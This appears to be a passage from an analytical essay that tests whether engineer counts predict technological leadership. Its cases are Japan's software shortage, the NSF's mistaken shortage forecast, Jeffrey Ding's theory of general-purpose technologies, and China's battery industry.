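The supply of software engineers is a better explanation. Counting new graduates and immigrants together, the United States gained 68 percent more IT workers than Japan in 1995 and nearly three times as many in 2001. Most of the change came from H-1B visas. The United States had just over twice Japan's population, so Japan added about a quarter more IT workers per head in 1995 but about a quarter fewer in 2001. Japan's real numbers were probably lower, because Arora and colleagues generously assumed that half of all the foreign researchers, engineers and transferred staff who entered Japan worked in IT.

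Japanese managers might instead have failed to see how important software had become. To test this, Arora and colleagues looked at what Japanese companies invented in their American laboratories:

| Where the invention was made | Share of patents that were for software |
|---|---|
| Japanese companies, in Japan | 6% |
| Japanese companies, in the United States | 24% |
| American companies, in the United States | about 17% |

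The managers invested in software in America, apparently because they could hire programmers there. If they had undervalued software, they would have neglected it in America too. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company might also put its software research in California to be near customers and partners. In the later visa lotteries, there was also little sign that winning an extra H-1B worker raised a firm's patenting.

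Japan's smaller population hurt its chances. With half as many people as the United States, it needed twice the American income per head to match the American economy. But the engineer comparison failed mainly because it counted the wrong specialists for the 1990s. Japan had the engineers it needed to make excellent memory chips, but it had been short of software engineers since the 1970s. That shortage mattered much less while most of the value was in hardware.

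### The American shortage that never came

While some Americans worried about Japan's engineers, the National Science Foundation predicted a shortage at home. Peter House, who ran its policy research division, and his colleagues produced a series of studies starting in 1985. Their best-known forecast was that the country would be short 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010.

House began with demography, as he explained in an interview for Mervis's *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*. The number of Americans of college age had been falling since the mid-1980s and would keep falling for years. If the same share of them studied science and engineering, universities would award fewer degrees in those subjects each year. House's team then added up the gaps:

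shortfall = sum over all years of (degrees expected from past levels − degrees projected)

This formula defined a "shortfall" as a drop in degrees below an earlier level. It did not measure how many scientists employers would want, so it would have shown a shortfall even if half of all scientists were out of work. The shortfall averaged roughly 27,000 degrees a year over about 25 years.

Readers mistook the number for a shortage of workers, and it changed as it spread. In 1988 a federal task force published a figure of 560,000, based on an early draft. A coalition of women's colleges changed this to 750,000 in a 1989 press release, and a Maryland newspaper repeated the new figure the next year. The mistaken 2005 count of Chinese and Indian engineers spread in much the same way.

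By 1991, a congressional committee was investigating whether political considerations had influenced the forecast, according to Mervis in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*. In 1992, experts told a House subcommittee that the work was "seriously flawed". According to West (1994), the shortage predicted to begin in the late 1980s "has never materialized", and many fields had more trained people than jobs.

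Part of the reason is that demand fell. The Cold War ended, defence budgets shrank and mathematicians who left the Soviet Union competed for the few academic posts available. The supply of scientists was also less fixed than the formula implied, because students change subjects when pay changes and employers can fill gaps with foreign graduates, as software companies did in the 1990s. In that decade the United States had too many scientists in some fields and too few software engineers, and a forecast of total degrees could not have predicted either.

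The forecast would have misled people about technological leadership even if the degree numbers had been correct. American companies regained the lead in IT during the 1990s, when the shortage was supposed to be growing.

### Ordinary engineers in the industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding has made the best historical argument that engineers matter a great deal, even though all three of these forecasts went wrong. He developed it in his Oxford thesis (2021) and later in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

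Scholars have usually explained changes in economic leadership by new industries. On this view, a country that dominates innovation in a fast-growing sector, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, earns large profits and overtakes its rivals. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, matter more. These technologies keep improving, have uses across most of the economy and combine well with other inventions. A country gets ahead by spreading such a technology widely, which takes decades and requires what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning education and training that give many ordinary engineers the relevant knowledge.

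He compares the two explanations in three industrial revolutions.

Britain led the first industrial revolution because machinery spread through many of its industries. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

Germany and the United States both challenged Britain in the Second Industrial Revolution, and the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. Germany had the star chemists, and in the 1890s British writers worried about its excellent technical schools. German scientists made more of the discoveries in chemistry, but American firms applied basic chemical processes in many industries.

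The United States stayed ahead of Japan in the third industrial revolution. Japan led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, so it should have overtaken the United States if new industries were decisive. Computers spread more widely in the American economy, especially in services. Ding also tests, across a larger group of countries, whether training in software engineering is linked to how far they computerised.

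The Japanese example is the most useful of the three because the usual explanation makes a clear prediction there that turned out to be wrong. Ding's account also fits Arora and colleagues' findings, although they studied invention within IT companies and he studied computer use by everyone else.

#### Which engineers to count

Ding's argument supports counting people with ordinary skills more than it supports counting graduates. Few of Britain's early engineers had a degree of any kind. They learned as apprentices, on the job or at evening lectures. A forecaster in 1800 who ranked countries by engineering degrees would have had no reason to expect Britain to lead.

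Independent research supports the importance of practical skills in Britain. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda propose that industry took off in regions that began with low wages and high mechanical skills, notably in metalworking. Because the skills came first, they could have helped to cause industrialisation. Comparing regions of Britain is a better test than comparing whole countries, because the regions shared a government and most of their laws.

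Skills can also follow technology. Becker, Dustmann and Ku (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle Between Skills and Technology*, describe how the steam engine started a cycle in which technology and skills reinforced each other. The regions that benefited had a wider range of skills in 1939 and had produced more innovations between 1877 and 1918. In such a cycle, a region has many engineers partly because it has already adopted the technology. Their number may still help predict the region's future, but training more engineers elsewhere would not necessarily have the same effect.

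Ding's explanation is also narrower than an account of national power. His book examines how the new technology made Britain more productive, assuming that technology was the main cause. He said on a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, that the book does not try to explain everything about Britain's rise.

Ding's theory gives ordinary engineers more weight than other historical theories do. When he applies it to AI, he finds the United States better placed than China to train the necessary people, even though China has more graduates. He bases this judgement on how well computer science and AI skills reach the rest of the economy. Microsoft's estimates, which put AI use higher in the United States than in China, fit his view so far, although they are weak evidence about AI use in factories.

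#### Ding's critics

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of the book and a reply from Ding. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, finds the history persuasive but thinks it has limited use for the future, because applying the theory requires knowing which new technology will turn out to be general-purpose. If green technology spread more widely than AI, for example, countries might need quite different institutions.

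Ding replies that researchers can identify such technologies fairly early, if not perfectly. Sergio Petralia, for instance, takes all the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many technical classes they belong to. A technology that appears in many classes is a better candidate. This partly answers the objection, and few people now doubt that AI has many uses.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a harder problem for forecasters, which is how to tell good skill infrastructure from bad in advance, instead of inferring that it was good because the technology spread. Ding concedes that he does not specify this. He writes that the form has changed from night lectures to computer science degrees while the function has stayed the same. But a forecaster has to choose something specific to count. In 1980 that would probably have been engineers, a measure on which Japan looked strong,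 when software skills would have been a better guide. AI may create the same difficulty if the people who spread it turn out to be nurses and accountants with a few months' training.

David Kang thinks Japan's failure to catch up with the United States can be explained without a theory of technology. Japan's population was much too small for its economy to match the American one, and it later grew slowly because its leaders put off reforms. China has four times as many people as the United States, so its economy could match the American one with a quarter of the American income per head.

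Ding answers that he measures power by a combination of economic size and efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s Japan's income per head reached about 85 percent of the American level, he writes, and its total economy about 71 percent. These two figures cannot use the same prices. A country with half the population and 85 percent of the income per head has an economy about 43 percent as large:

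0.5 × 0.85 ≈ 0.43

The 71 percent figure probably reflects the strong yen, which raised Japanese prices in dollar terms. By the lower figure, Kang is right that Japan was far from matching the American economy. But Ding set out to explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up, and population does not explain that.

A further difficulty is that, in Ding's theory, decades can pass between the arrival of a technology and its effect on productivity. A forecaster who counts AI engineers in 2026 may not learn whether the count was useful until the 2040s. Drezner sees this delay as a problem for politicians with short time horizons. It also means that the theory has very few completed tests.

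### Batteries and electric cars

China's lead in batteries is the most popular recent example of engineers giving a country a technological advantage. McBride (2026) recounts in *Battery Geopolitics* that American oil and car companies and NASA tested early lithium-ion prototypes in the 1960s and 1970s, and that a Japanese company later brought the batteries to market in camcorders. South Korean and Japanese companies led production until the late 2010s. By 2025, two Chinese companies had just over half of the world market.

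People cite the growth in China's engineers from 5.2 million in 2000 to 17.7 million in 2020. A column in the Macau Daily Times reports that investors now speak of an "engineer dividend" and expect it to help China challenge American dominance in technology generally. They base this forecast for other industries partly on a past success.

#### Evidence for the engineers

Chinese car and battery companies employ huge numbers of engineers. BYD, which makes both cars and batteries, has more than 120,000, according to 东北网 (2026), a Chinese news site. BYD recruited over 50,000 new graduates between 2023 and 2025 and put nearly 80 percent of them into research and development. That is about 13,000 research and development recruits a year, nearly fifty times the number of researchers and engineers on DeepSeek's V4 model. Only a country with a very large number of technical graduates could supply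 several companies like this at once.

Some of the training is also unusually specialised. China has close to 50 graduate programmes in battery chemistry or closely related subjects, according to The Star's *China's formula for tech prowess* (2024). Researchers in China write 65.5 percent of widely cited technical papers on batteries, and those in the United States write 12 percent.

Engineers may also explain part of China's cost advantage. McBride finds a cost gap of 24 to 50 percent between European lithium-iron-phosphate cells, a cheaper type, and Chinese imports. Cheaper materials and machinery account for some of the gap, but he considers efficient production the most important cause, especially in a factory's early months, when it wastes a lot of material. Experienced process engineers reduce that waste. They probably also help Chinese companies develop new electric models faster than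 older carmakers do, 30 percent faster according to one assessment in ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Electric Vehicle and Battery Industries?* (2024).

*Beyond subsidies* (Fan, 2026) concludes that engineers, deep supply chains and the ability to carry out policy matter as much as spending. None of this evidence measures how much of China's lead would disappear if it had fewer engineers.

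#### Evidence for subsidy and scale

Economists have measured the effects of subsidy and scale more directly. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, in *Drive Down the Cost*, used sales and prices of electric cars in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020 to work out what each supplier's batteries cost to make. They found that a supplier's costs fell by 9.2 percent every time its total past output doubled, after allowing for industry-wide technical progress and economies of scale. A supplier that had made ten times as many batteries would have costs about 27 percent lower:

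1 − 0.908^(log₂ 10) ≈ 0.27

This learning by doing accounted for 42 percent of the fall in costs, and technical progress across the industry accounted for 34 percent, according to the summary in SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*. Battery chemistry, input prices and economies of scale explain the rest.

In the model, subsidies alone would have added 0.83 million electric car sales and learning alone 2.83 million, but together they added 6.06 million. Subsidies and learning strengthened each other because each extra sale gave a supplier more experience, which lowered the price of the next car.

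The clearest evidence of cause comes from 2016, when China began to pay subsidies only for cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers. Sales by Chinese battery makers then grew much faster than those of their Japanese and Korean competitors, and cars with Chinese batteries became cheaper more quickly. The number of Chinese engineers did not jump in 2016, so it cannot explain the sudden change. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the same rule would have harmed China overall if it had come five years later.

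In a separate study, *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government financial incentives for electric vehicles led to about 4 percent more innovation by the companies that received them.

Subsidies and engineers are compatible explanations, however. SCCEI lists adjusting equipment, cutting waste and building a skilled workforce among the things companies learn, and engineers do all three. Without engineers, Chinese suppliers might have learned more slowly from each battery they made. A researcher could test this by comparing learning rates at suppliers with many and few engineers, or at the same supplier's factories in different countries.

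#### The same engineers elsewhere

Other countries provide a rough test of how well engineer counts predict industrial success. India has about 70 percent as many STEM graduates as China, but McBride expects all emerging and developing economies outside China to have only about 217 gigawatt-hours of battery production capacity in 2030, mostly in India and Indonesia, compared with at least 5,862 in China. India's capacity would be less than 4 percent of China's. South Korea trains far fewer STEM graduates than either country, yet three of the ten largest battery companies are Korean.

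China's other industries are also a useful comparison because they all recruited from the same pool of engineers. Chinese companies tried for decades to catch up with foreign makers of petrol engines and never took the lead. Electric cars gave them a fresh start because batteries made much of their rivals' experience less valuable. *The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* describes this change as a technological revolution, in which newcomers can displace established companies. China's large engineering workforce did not create this opportunity, but it may have allowed the country to use it quickly.

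Training also followed demand. By July 2025 China's electric car industry was short of more than a million professionals, according to the Henan provincial government's *China's NEV boom drives shortage of over 1m professionals, sparks industry-academia partnership* (2025). One carmaker, Changan, was working with more than 20 universities to fill its vacancies. The industry had grown through subsidies and a large home market, and its growth was now producing specialists who will look like a cause of its success in later statistics.

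Xing, Liu and Zhang attribute the rise of China's electric car industry to government policy combined with competition, learning by doing and a dense domestic supply chain. This is the most convincing account at present. A large supply of engineers probably made fast growth possible and kept its costs low, but policy and timing better explain why China took the lead in this industry and not in others.

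### Choosing cases with hindsight

People choose historical examples of technology races after they know who won. Looking only at winners shows how often winners had many engineers, but a forecaster needs to know how often countries with many engineers win, and the two rates can be very different.

Suppose historians examined 100 attempts by countries to lead an industry. In 50 the country had many engineers, and five of these succeeded. In the other 50 it had few, and one succeeded. Five of the six winners (83 percent) had many engineers, so a history of the winners alone would make engineer counts look like a strong predictor. The count is somewhat useful in this example, because 10 percent of attempts succeeded with many engineers and 2 percent with few, but a forecaster who bet on every country with many engineers would lose nine times out of ten.

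A list of industrial successes makes engineer counts look more predictive than they are, and a list of well-known scares has the opposite bias. The Soviet, Japanese and American episodes are famous because the forecasts were embarrassingly wrong. An engineer scare that came true gets less attention because it looks like ordinary foresight.

A forecast is even harder to score when people react to it. The United States spent heavily on science education after Sputnik, and some of the people it trained presumably helped it stay ahead. DeWitt's count may have been a fair warning of what would have happened without that spending. But anyone whose forecast fails can make the same excuse, so it should carry little weight without evidence that the reaction was large enough to change the result.

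Writers can also choose the technology and year that suit their argument. Soviet engineer counts were a good predictor for rockets in 1960 but a poor one for computers in 1970, and Japan's were good for memory chips in 1988 but poor for software in 2000. Ding reduces this problem by including Japan, where the expected change of leadership did not happen, and by making a forecast about AI before the outcome is known. But his theory is still based on only three industrial revolutions, and he knew who had won each of them when he built it.

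| Case | Measure people used | Forecast | Outcome | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1950s | Graduates a year, two to three times the American number | Soviet technology would overtake American technology | Early lead in space, large lag in computing | The state concentrated resources on rockets, and much of the engineering workforce did routine production work |
| Germany, around 1900 | Leading scientists and technical schools | Germany would displace Britain as the leading industrial economy | The United States took the lead | Machine tools and mechanical skills spread more widely in American industry |
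| Japan, 1980s | Engineers per head, about twice the American rate | Japan would lead in computing and overtake the American economy | Lead in memory chips, then decline as software grew | Too few software engineers, narrower use of computers and a smaller population |
| United States, late 1980s | Projected fall in science and engineering degrees | Shortfall of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010 | Surpluses in many fields and an American recovery in IT | The projection left out demand, changes of subject and immigration |
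| China, batteries and electric cars | Engineers, up from 5.2 to 17.7 million in 20 years | An "engineer dividend" across technology, mostly claimed after the success | World lead in batteries | Subsidies, good timing and production experience, which a large supply of engineers probably made more effective |
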